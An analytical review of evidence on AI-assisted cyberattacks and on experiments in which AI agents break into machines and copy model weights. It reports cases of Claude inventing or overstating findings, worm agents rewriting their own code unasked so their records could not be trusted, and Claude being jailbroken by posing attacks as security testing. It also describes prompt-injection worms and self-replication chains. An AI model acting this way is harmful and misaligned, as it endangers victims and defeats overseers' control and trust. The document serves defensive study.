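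Google also said these tools have limits. They find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, and they work faster but less stealthily, leaving traces that help defenders catch them. Irregular's stealth tests of GPT-6 Astra had similar results. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Defenders still have to spend time checking which ones work.

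In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One would expect this rise if AI were helping attackers find flaws, but the count alone cannot confirm that, because it includes zero-days whether or not attackers used AI to find them. A single month can also be unusual, and defenders with better tools will notice more attacks.

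### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees only its own users, so an attacker who does his research with Gemini and writes malware with Claude will look less dangerous to both companies than he is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers increasingly combine several models. Each company's partial view also makes their reports harder to compare. If OpenAI reports more scams and Anthropic more malware, criminals may prefer different products for different jobs, or the two companies may be looking for different things.

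A refusal also doesn't show a company what the user did next. OpenAI described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned more only because the same user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort behind the campaign used AI models that its staff ran on their own equipment.

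The largest gap in the evidence is attackers' use of open-weight models on their own computers. Markovic reports that the automated system Google described in November used both leading commercial models and locally run ones, so we know this happens, but we don't know how often. The gap probably most distorts our picture of state hackers, the most important group, because state agencies have the money to run their own models and good reason to hide what they ask them.

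Some criminal AI services that are sold as independent depend on commercial models. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, which was sold to criminals as a custom-built AI, used commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. The companies behind those models can in principle see that traffic, so not everything sold on criminal markets is hidden from them.

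AI companies can report only the attackers they catch among their users. Careless attackers are easier to catch, and Google acted against some groups partly because they made mistakes in hiding themselves. Samples of banned users may therefore overrepresent clumsy attackers. Stolen accounts make detection even harder, because the attacker looks like a paying customer. According to The National CIO Review, Google found that prices for stolen AI accounts on criminal markets more than doubled in 2026. This figure is better evidence that the trade exists than of its size, because Google sells security services and rising prices are at best a rough measure of demand.

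Selection can also exaggerate the danger. Companies choose striking cases for their reports, and Anthropic chose accounts with plenty of detail, so its sample may favour people who used Claude heavily. The reports also have no comparison group of attackers who don't use AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that all attackers now use AI in some capacity and have benefited from it. If he is right, we learn very little about how much AI helped an attacker from knowing that they used it.

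### How much of the rise could better detection explain?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise in riskier accounts. For every 100 low-risk accounts, there were about 50 of medium risk or higher in the first half of the study and about 128 in the second. If the real mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic would need to have become about two and a half times better at finding riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones.

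That is a large change for one year, but it's possible for a company that was still building its detection systems. The move towards account discovery and data theft, which Guru and colleagues cite as a sign of real change, was measured on the same accounts, so filters that became better at spotting live intrusions would also produce it. Newer models could also raise scores without any change in the users, because the score partly measures how much the model contributed. Anthropic could find out more by running its current filters on records from early 2025, if it still has them.

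Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. This may well be true, but a change in the proportions of a selected sample can't establish it, because the mix of attackers could become more worrying even while their number fell.

Investigations that start from the victim avoid some of these problems, because they include attackers no AI company has noticed. Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still resulted from basic human and organisational failures. Its sample also has gaps, because it includes only victims who discovered the break-in and called for help, and its conclusion predates the automated attacks that Google reported in autumn 2026. For 2025, though, it is a strong reason not to read Anthropic's figures, which show hundreds of people using Claude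 to build malware, as a count of successful AI attacks.

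## Has AI run real attacks, and what did it add?

Since mid-2025, AI agents have done most of the technical work in several real attacks, though people still chose the victims and decided what to do with the stolen data. It is much less clear how many of these attacks would have failed, or never happened, without AI. Most accounts come from the company whose model the attackers used or from a security firm that saw part of the attack, and neither can observe what the attackers would have done without AI.

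### Data extortion in summer 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* (2025), there were at least 17 victims, including healthcare organisations, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. GTG-2002 threatened to publish sensitive records, rather than encrypting victims' files and demanding money for the key as ransomware groups usually do. Some of its demands reached half a million dollars.

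Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude had carried out the operation "end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might have taken a team, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic described the case more cautiously in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), saying that the attacker had got in through compromised remote-access connections and that people had directed the operation throughout. Both descriptions can be true if Claude worked at every stage while a person told it what to do next.

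### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a far more automated campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

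The group's harness divided the work among several copies of Claude, which mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few later points to approve the start of an actual attack, to approve the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in and testing it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and giving approval. The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending that the work was defensive security testing.

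Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and pattern of the requests, which reached several per second at peak times. The estimate describes how the group divided its work. It doesn't measure uplift, because a state-backed group might have given the same tasks to human hackers, who would have been slower.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

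The evidence for this campaign comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group did, and it did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

### Ransomware run by an agent

In late June 2026, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack on an organisation's database server. The security company Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer and considers this the first documented case of a language model driving a whole extortion operation. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent first entered another machine through a known vulnerability and searched it for passwords and keys. It then attacked the database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and entire databases, and left a ransom note.

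Sysdig had several reasons to think that a model was making the decisions. The attack code contained plain-language explanations of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use only once. When one login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working fix 31 seconds later. It also responded to text on the first machine in a way that required understanding it. Clark describes this text as planted, which suggests that the first machine was a decoy. If so, the break-in is weak evidence of what the agent could do against a well-defended machine.

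The agent encrypted the records with a random key that it never saved, so the victim could not have recovered them by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to an active wallet. Clark cannot tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the attacker owns the wallet. A comment in the agent's code said that it had copied the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

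In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), Clark explains that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. A person had probably also obtained the database's administrator password in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* corrects coverage that described the attack as having no human oversight. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the agent negotiated with the victim, but Sysdig's own account mentions only the ransom note and a contact address. Mascellino's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) reports that the attacker returned in July with a program designed to destroy AI model files.

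AI has played a smaller part in other ransomware attacks. IBM found a program it calls Slopoly in an attack by the criminal group Hive0163 and concluded that AI had probably written it. The attackers got in by tricking someone into running a harmful command, then used Slopoly to keep control of the machine. The program worked well enough for this, though IBM judged it technically mediocre, according to VPNCentral's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack*.

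### Larger campaigns in 2026

The most detailed cases of 2026 come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Group | Targets | Outcome reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian state-linked espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
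| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; access to a retailer's live systems; citizen records from a government agency |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Many companies, including software providers and an airline | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of a software company |
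| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the criminal wanted $1.5–2.5 million |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties, media and think tanks | Internal access to at least 14 |

Several of these attacks were very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

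GTG-20006 used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. The Lockheed Martin researchers who described the kill chain in 2011 expected attackers to reuse their tools because new ones were expensive. This case is direct evidence that AI can lower that cost, although Anthropic adds only that capable attackers could, in theory, now change their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

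People still made the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose targets, reviewed results and worked out how to make money. Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the damage. Automation did not guarantee success either. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model after trying more than a dozen ways.

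Attackers had also begun to check for invented findings, which had been a problem for GTG-1002. GTG-50020's system retested each finding before accepting it, and the activist behind GTG-50029 used agents to vet findings from different models. Some attackers still made basic mistakes. One ShinyHunters affiliate left his server's address and several of his access codes exposed.

Many of these attackers stole the access keys of Anthropic's customers and ran their attacks at the customers' expense. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

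Anthropic is again the main source for these cases, though Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on a method that GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests. Some details come only from the attackers, such as their claim that they could control an energy company's car chargers. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. None of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so weaker models were enough for everything in the table.

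### Malware that consults a model

Some newer malware gets code from a language model while it is running and uses it, whereas ordinary malware carries all its instructions with it. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported the first such families it had identified, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. They can generate new scripts on a victim's machine and disguise their own code to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) reports that PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini for this, and links PROMPTSTEAL to the Russian state group APT28.

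Another program, HONESTCUE, uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs more malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that HONESTCUE runs this code in memory, which leaves fewer files for security software to find. Google described the program as an experiment.

The model has a narrower role here than in the GTG-1002 campaign. It supplies pieces of code, but the program's author decided in advance when to request them and how to use them. Relying on a commercial model is a weakness, because the provider can block the account and a defender may notice an office computer contacting an AI service for no good reason.

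Researchers have built similar programs, which are easy to confuse with criminal ones. A team at New York University made a ransomware prototype in which language models scanned a system, picked out valuable files, chose a method of attack and wrote a ransom note tailored to the victim. The team tested it in a controlled environment, according to Mr Branding's *AI Models Can Now Run Ransomware Attacks on Their Own, Study Finds* (2025). The prototype is evidence of what models could do in 2025, but not of what criminals were doing.

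### The case that AI gives attackers real uplift

AI could let beginners do skilled work or let skilled attackers run more attacks, and Anthropic believes it does both. The company judges AI's help to attackers by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning.

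The cases give this view considerable support. The activist behind GTG-50029 worked alone to build a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Operators in the ShinyHunters cases often set a general goal and left the agent to figure out an unfamiliar system. Axios reports that, in a case investigated by the security company Sygnia, one hacker used AI to finish an attack on cloud systems in 72 hours, when it would normally have taken weeks.

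However, a person who works alone may already be skilled. One of the students in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. These cases are therefore better evidence that a few capable people can do the work of many than that beginners can do expert work.

JadePuffer is a more plausible example of AI helping a beginner. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. But the operation could not return the victim's data, something any competent extortionist would be able to do. AI may have lowered the skill needed to destroy a database more than the skill needed to make money from doing so.

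### The case that AI adds less than it seems

Sceptics can point out that attackers already had tools for most of these steps. GTG-1002 relied mainly on freely available security-testing software, and the code it wrote mostly connected that software to Claude. Clark found nothing novel or sophisticated in JadePuffer's individual techniques. Criminals were scanning for weak systems and selling stolen data and access long before they had AI agents. If an attacker could have bought a tool or hired someone for the same step, AI only saved money and time.

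Attackers also still mostly use known techniques. Throughout its 2026 cases, Anthropic found attackers relying on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and no operation depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Markovic notes that even the fully automated system Google reported in November exploited flaws that already had patches.

There are exceptions. GTG-50029 used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to break into at least four sites. One of GTG-10007's automated research systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though a model's report of a flaw may be wrong.

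Sceptics are right about what attackers do but give too little weight to cost. A criminal attacks when the expected reward exceeds the expense. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the expense while leaving the reward much the same, so targets that were once not worth attacking become profitable. An old technique can then do more damage because attackers try it in more places. This mainly threatens organisations that have neglected basic security. Patches and better password protection would still stop many of the attacks.

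The help attackers get from AI may also depend on commercial models for now. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models, which require more expertise and computing power. If he is right, a provider that blocks an attacker takes away more help than it would if the attacker could easily switch to an open-weight model.

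### What the incident statistics show

Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes a large annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. For the first time in the study's 19 years, this was the most common way in, overtaking stolen login details. Verizon also says that AI has shortened the time attackers need from months to hours.

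The 31% covers all breaches that began with a vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI. Because it is a share, it can rise even if attackers exploit no more flaws, as long as they use fewer stolen passwords. The data come from 2025, before the release of the models that made the largest advances in hacking. Slow repairs may matter as much as faster attacks. Organisations in the study took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions, according to jcmunera.pages.dev (2026).

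Verizon's study includes a section on 793 attackers whom Anthropic had banned from Claude. The typical attacker asked for help with about 15 techniques. That section and Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts both draw on Anthropic's records from nearly the same months, so they should count as one body of evidence.

IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations, reported in ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, measures harm more directly by estimating what breaches cost. It covers only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, so it would leave out a theft as large as the airline case, where attackers reached the records of tens of millions of passengers. An average cost per breach also cannot show whether breaches are becoming more common.

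### Telling more attacks from better attacks

AI could increase the number of attacks, the share that succeed or the harm each one does, and these three need not rise together. Suppose a criminal attacks 10 organisations a month and breaks into two. With cheap AI agents, he attacks 100 and breaks into 10. His success rate has halved, but he has five times as many victims. If most of them are small firms with little to steal, the total harm may rise much less than fivefold.

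Researchers could track the number of attacks by leaving the same kinds of decoy machines online for years and counting attempts against them. Measuring the success rate also requires records of failed attacks, which incident reports rarely contain. Anthropic's cases give some figures, such as GTG-50029's access to at least 14 of 42 targets, but there is no matching figure for the same attacker without AI. To measure harm, researchers would need to know what all victims paid, including those too small to make the news, how long their services were down and what happened to their stolen data.

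Even good figures on all of this would leave the cause uncertain, because defences and criminal markets change too. Records of one group's attacks before and after it adopted AI would help. So would a controlled study that gave novices and experts the same practice targets and randomly assigned some of each to work with AI. The others should have ordinary hacking tools and internet access, since sceptics argue that these already provide most of the help. Comparing the gains of novices and experts would show whether AI narrows the gap between them or helps experts just as much. Researchers would still need incident data to learn whether more people attempt attacks once the work becomes easier.

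## Can an AI system copy itself to other machines?

Since 2025, several research teams have shown that an AI system can put a working copy of itself on another machine. In May 2026, one team had the system break into the other machine first. The researchers controlled all the computers involved, and in every experiment they made some part of the task easier than it would be on a stranger's network. That part differed between experiments, so their success rates are hard to compare.

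### Instructions, worms and weights

"Self-spreading AI" can mean that instructions spread, that a worm spreads or that a model does.

Instructions can pass between AI applications without anyone breaking into a computer. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a text aimed at AI email assistants. Some assistants look up old messages when they write new ones. If an assistant retrieves the text and treats it as an instruction, it may copy the text into outgoing mail, where another person's assistant can pick it up. The text contains no model, so it can only spread where people have already installed one. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this type on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents run for long periods and can use tools, so a harmful instruction could do more there than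 in an email program.

An AI-driven worm breaks into computers. Its copies may contain only a harness and rely on a model running on another machine. In that case, they can no longer plan new attacks if defenders cut the connection to the model.

A model that copies its own weights avoids this dependence. Each copy can run by itself, so switching off the original doesn't stop the others. This kind of copying matters most for loss of control, but it is also the most demanding, because the weights can take up more than 100 gigabytes and the receiving machine needs the hardware to run them.

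### Early tests of separate steps

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, tests the parts of self-replication separately: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of storage, setting up a model on new hardware and staying there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

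For that result, a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model could score well and still fail most of the time. If a single attempt has a 7% chance of success, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success about half the time. RepliBench also didn't test whether an agent could carry out all the steps in one run, where an early failure would end the attempt.

According to Air and colleagues, success in AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI saw no model try to replicate unprompted. A 60% score on these tests does not mean that a model would have a 60% chance of copying itself onto a machine it had to find and break into.

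OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran similar tests of separate steps in self-copying between April 2024 and February 2025. They concluded that their models could do only a few of the most important steps, mainly because the models were weak at planning, problem-solving and persistence. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai doubted this conclusion and tested the whole process instead.

### Copying with access already granted

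In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues count a replication as successful only if the system creates a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. The copy must answer requests and keep working if the original stops. Copies of closed models such as OpenAI's o1 would still depend on the developer's servers, so the team used open-weight models.

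Researchers put 32 models into the same general-purpose harness and gave each one ten trials. They told each model to copy itself but did not explain how. Eleven succeeded. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. A 10% rate is one success in ten trials, so the 11 include systems that could copy themselves only occasionally.

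Only models that scored above a certain level on LiveBench, a test of general skill, could copy themselves. This ability seems to come with general competence, as hacking skill does. Some systems also coped with missing software or too little disk space, and a few shut down other programs that were in the way.

By the team's definition, though, the system already had access to the target. The target was also a container, a walled-off environment on the same physical server, so the weights did not have to cross the internet. The agents' task was close to the ordinary work of an administrator installing software on a new machine. The models of 2024 could sometimes do it, which left breaking into the target machine as the main missing step.

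### Joining the break-in to the copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could both break into another machine and copy a model to it. The target machine ran a web application with one planted vulnerability. After breaking in, the agent had to copy the model and its harness there and start them. The researchers gave the agent its goal and the target's address, but it had to find the vulnerability and choose a method itself. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

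The table gives the results for the first target. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success in all runs | Success in runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 40 (73%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 82 (15%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 59 (27%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
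| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 124 (7%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 26 | 0 of 25 |

The 81% figure for Opus 4.6 leaves out four runs in which the model refused. More importantly, Opus 4.6 installed copies of a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than of itself. Anthropic keeps the weights of Opus 4.6 private, so the researchers supplied those of Qwen, an open-weight model. This would not be self-replication by the Fudan team's definition, because the copy is a different and weaker system than the one that made it. If Anthropic had cut off Opus 4.6 afterwards, the Qwen copies would have kept running, but any further attacks would have depended on Qwen's abilities.

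Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had caught up on narrow hacking tasks by July, but it is larger than the Qwen models in the table, so a copy of it needs a more powerful machine.

The figures that exclude refusals are the better guide to what someone building a worm could achieve, because he can rephrase a request or train the refusals out of an open-weight model. The figures for all runs are closer to what these models do as released. Excluding refusals more than doubles GPT-5.4's success rate.

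Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, which the researchers describe as a match. But GPT-5.4 had to transfer and start a much larger model, with about 119 gigabytes of weights. It also did the whole job as one agent, while the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent that started fresh. The equal percentages are therefore weak evidence about which model is more skilled. The Qwen3.6-27B result is important because a model that runs on one GPU broke into a machine and installed itself there in more than a quarter of all runs.

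### Where the attempts failed

Nearly every closed model could break in. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, and six of its copies worked. In 20 other runs it started the model on the target but never got an answer from it. Opus 4.6 was hardly better at breaking in, and its much higher score comes from installing the model properly.

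OpenAI's models improved in a similar way. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 runs where the model did not refuse, although GPT-5 usually got into the target. GPT-5.4 produced 12 working copies in 36 such runs.

The targets were easy, so these results are weak evidence of how the models compare as hackers. But they show that the best systems had trouble copying a model until early 2026, and that one model family mostly overcame this difficulty within nine months.

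Qwen3.5-122B had trouble at both stages. It gained full control in 30 of 47 runs, started the second agent in 15 of those and produced nine working copies. Air and colleagues say runs that failed after the handover usually filled the model's working memory or waited too long for the transfer, and they do not regard these failures as limits of the model's ability. That reading is generous, because the experiment measures whether agents finish the job, but such failures are probably easier to fix than a lack of hacking skill.

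### Chains of copies

A worm needs copies that can make further copies. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful replication, used it as the attacker in the next round and gave it a new target with a different type of vulnerability. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% in the second round and 6% in the third. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that one chain, with one attempt at each step, gets all the way through:

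0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

Multiplying the success rates of the rounds gives about one in a thousand, which is only a rough estimate for a full chain. The rates can be multiplied because each later round began from a machine where the previous copy had worked.

The rates are based on 9, 10 and 6 successes. With nine successes in 47 runs, the true rate for the first round could plausibly be between 10% and 33%, and multiplying the rates increases the uncertainty. The model also refused in 77 of 124 runs in the first round, none of 114 in the second and 327 of 421 in the third. If refusals count as failures, the chance of success in all three rounds falls to about one in 11,000. The rounds also used different vulnerabilities, so the rates may have fallen because the targets were harder rather than because the copies got worse.

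In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent for each new round. When the agent had to start its successor itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. These results are too few to show how much difficulty the extra step adds, but a chain of copies that continues without human help has to include it.

The team also ran one full chain with no help. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It broke into the American machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different vulnerability. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. If the model's 33% success rate applied at every step, such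 a chain would succeed about once in 28 tries. But that rate comes from one target, and a single completed chain shows only that this kind of copying is possible.

A single chain is also a poor model of a worm, because a real worm could try again after failing and each copy could attack many machines. The worm would grow as long as each copy made, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removed it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on suitable machines to make one new copy. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiment, so 17 attempts might take most of a day. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 Mandiant report that companies took a median of 10 days to notice an intruder. A worm with a low success rate could therefore still spread if suitable machines were plentiful, but if they were rare, even a high success rate would achieve little.

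### The Toronto worm

The prototype by Guan and colleagues, mostly from the University of Toronto, followed in June 2026. It gives a better picture of spread across a network because its copies could choose among many machines and retry the difficult ones. The team ran it 15 times for seven days each, starting from one machine. It correctly identified the vulnerability on 31 of the 33 machines and gained full control of 23 on the way to its average of 20 copies. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

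Only 44% of the worm's attempts gave it full control of a machine. In two-thirds of the failures, it had picked a sensible approach but written faulty code. Retrying made up for much of this, but less than it would have if attempts were independent. In that case, three tries per machine would have succeeded against 82% of machines. After a whole week the worm controlled only about 70%, so repeated attempts must have failed on some machines.

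Copying succeeded more often, on 88% of the machines the worm had taken over. But the model had kept making errors when it tried to install the worm unaided, so the researchers gave it ready-made installation tools and left it to deal with whatever went wrong. The Palisade agents had to work out the installation themselves, so the 88% is not comparable with the figures in the table.

Most of the 20 copies were also copies of the harness alone. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. Even on those, the worm did not install its model during the main runs, because the researchers had 30 GPUs and let all the copies share them. They tested full installation separately on machines with GPUs attached, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the GPUs may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from one machine that could run the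 model. The network results are therefore strong evidence for an AI-driven worm but weaker evidence for a model spreading its own weights.

The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines whose vulnerabilities became public only after its model's training had ended. It could consult the published descriptions of those vulnerabilities, and it succeeded more often than it did overall.

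Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after an attack or a copy attempt failed, although nobody had asked it to improve itself. The researchers therefore could not trust the worm's own records of what it had done, so they checked each machine independently. They also placed the containment controls outside the machines the worm could reach.

In later experiments at Fudan University, models given a little prompting also broke into remote computers and copied themselves there to get more resources.

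### Anthropic's forecast for household devices

All the model-copying described so far needed a machine with a powerful GPU. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether models could copy themselves to cheap household devices instead. Their report for Anthropic contains laboratory experiments and a forecast, but no observations of worms spreading in the wild. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the report's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

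One experiment tested whether Android TV boxes could run a language model. The researchers bought 15 boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them, since no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, it needs about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens, and an agent can easily use that many on one task. In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

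Researchers tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. They planted the worm on one computer and gave it the task of finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better at setting up a model when earlier copies left them notes, with success rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

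If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they think small self-copying models may be possible soon after. They expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months, provided the worm kept finding vulnerable devices and nobody removed it. Owners rarely check what their TV boxes are doing, and no company could switch off all the copies at once.

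Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The first two points matter little for misuse, because a criminal would also launch the worm and tell it to spread. They are relevant to whether a system would spread unprompted, which the experiment did not test. The missing login is a more serious objection, and Zhou and Freeman concede that it makes their result an upper limit on success against real devices.

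Another weakness directly affects the forecast. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 was therefore installing some smaller model, much as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. For the worm to sustain itself, the small model on the devices would have to direct it, while running at a speed closer to a TV box's than a data centre's. Zhou and Freeman call their forecast date a rough estimate, and it covers the model's skill more than its speed.

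Anthropic expects small models to be capable of this soon. Qwen3.6-27B, which is about as small, had already copied itself across four machines in May, but those were servers that each had a GPU made for AI work, and installing a model on such a machine is routine. A TV box has little memory and unfamiliar hardware, and several boxes have to be used together to run one model. It is still unclear how soon a small model could copy itself to less powerful machines.

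### How far the tests are from a real network

Each team made copying easier in a different way. The Fudan systems already had access to their target, and Anthropic's devices were left open to access. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one exploitable vulnerability and no active defences. Palisade's targets each had one simple vulnerability and nothing to detect or slow an attacker. They also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them through the web application, which Air and colleagues say real applications rarely do. On a real server, the agent would usually have to find another way from the application into the rest of the machine.

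The Palisade agents also started with a known target. A worm on the internet would have to find its own targets, each with a vulnerability the model could exploit and enough GPU memory to run the model. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, a type of GPU that AI companies use, while Qwen3.6-27B needed one A100, which is somewhat older. Air and colleagues believe that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. Guan and colleagues note that millions of suitable GPUs have shipped over the past four years. However, only a small share of publicly reachable servers have one.

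In Live Science's coverage of the Palisade experiment, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert, Watkins, argues that a full language model is much harder to copy than a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. Watkins considers criminals who use AI to speed up familiar attacks the more realistic danger for now. Air and colleagues partly agree, writing that the most capable systems would first have to obtain their own weights and might then need specialised equipment to run them.

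But the argument about Mythos does not apply to small models. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for one or two dollars an hour, and the model fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Moving the weights is slow and conspicuous, but that did not stop the chain from Canada to India. In some runs, agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though the researchers had not suggested this.

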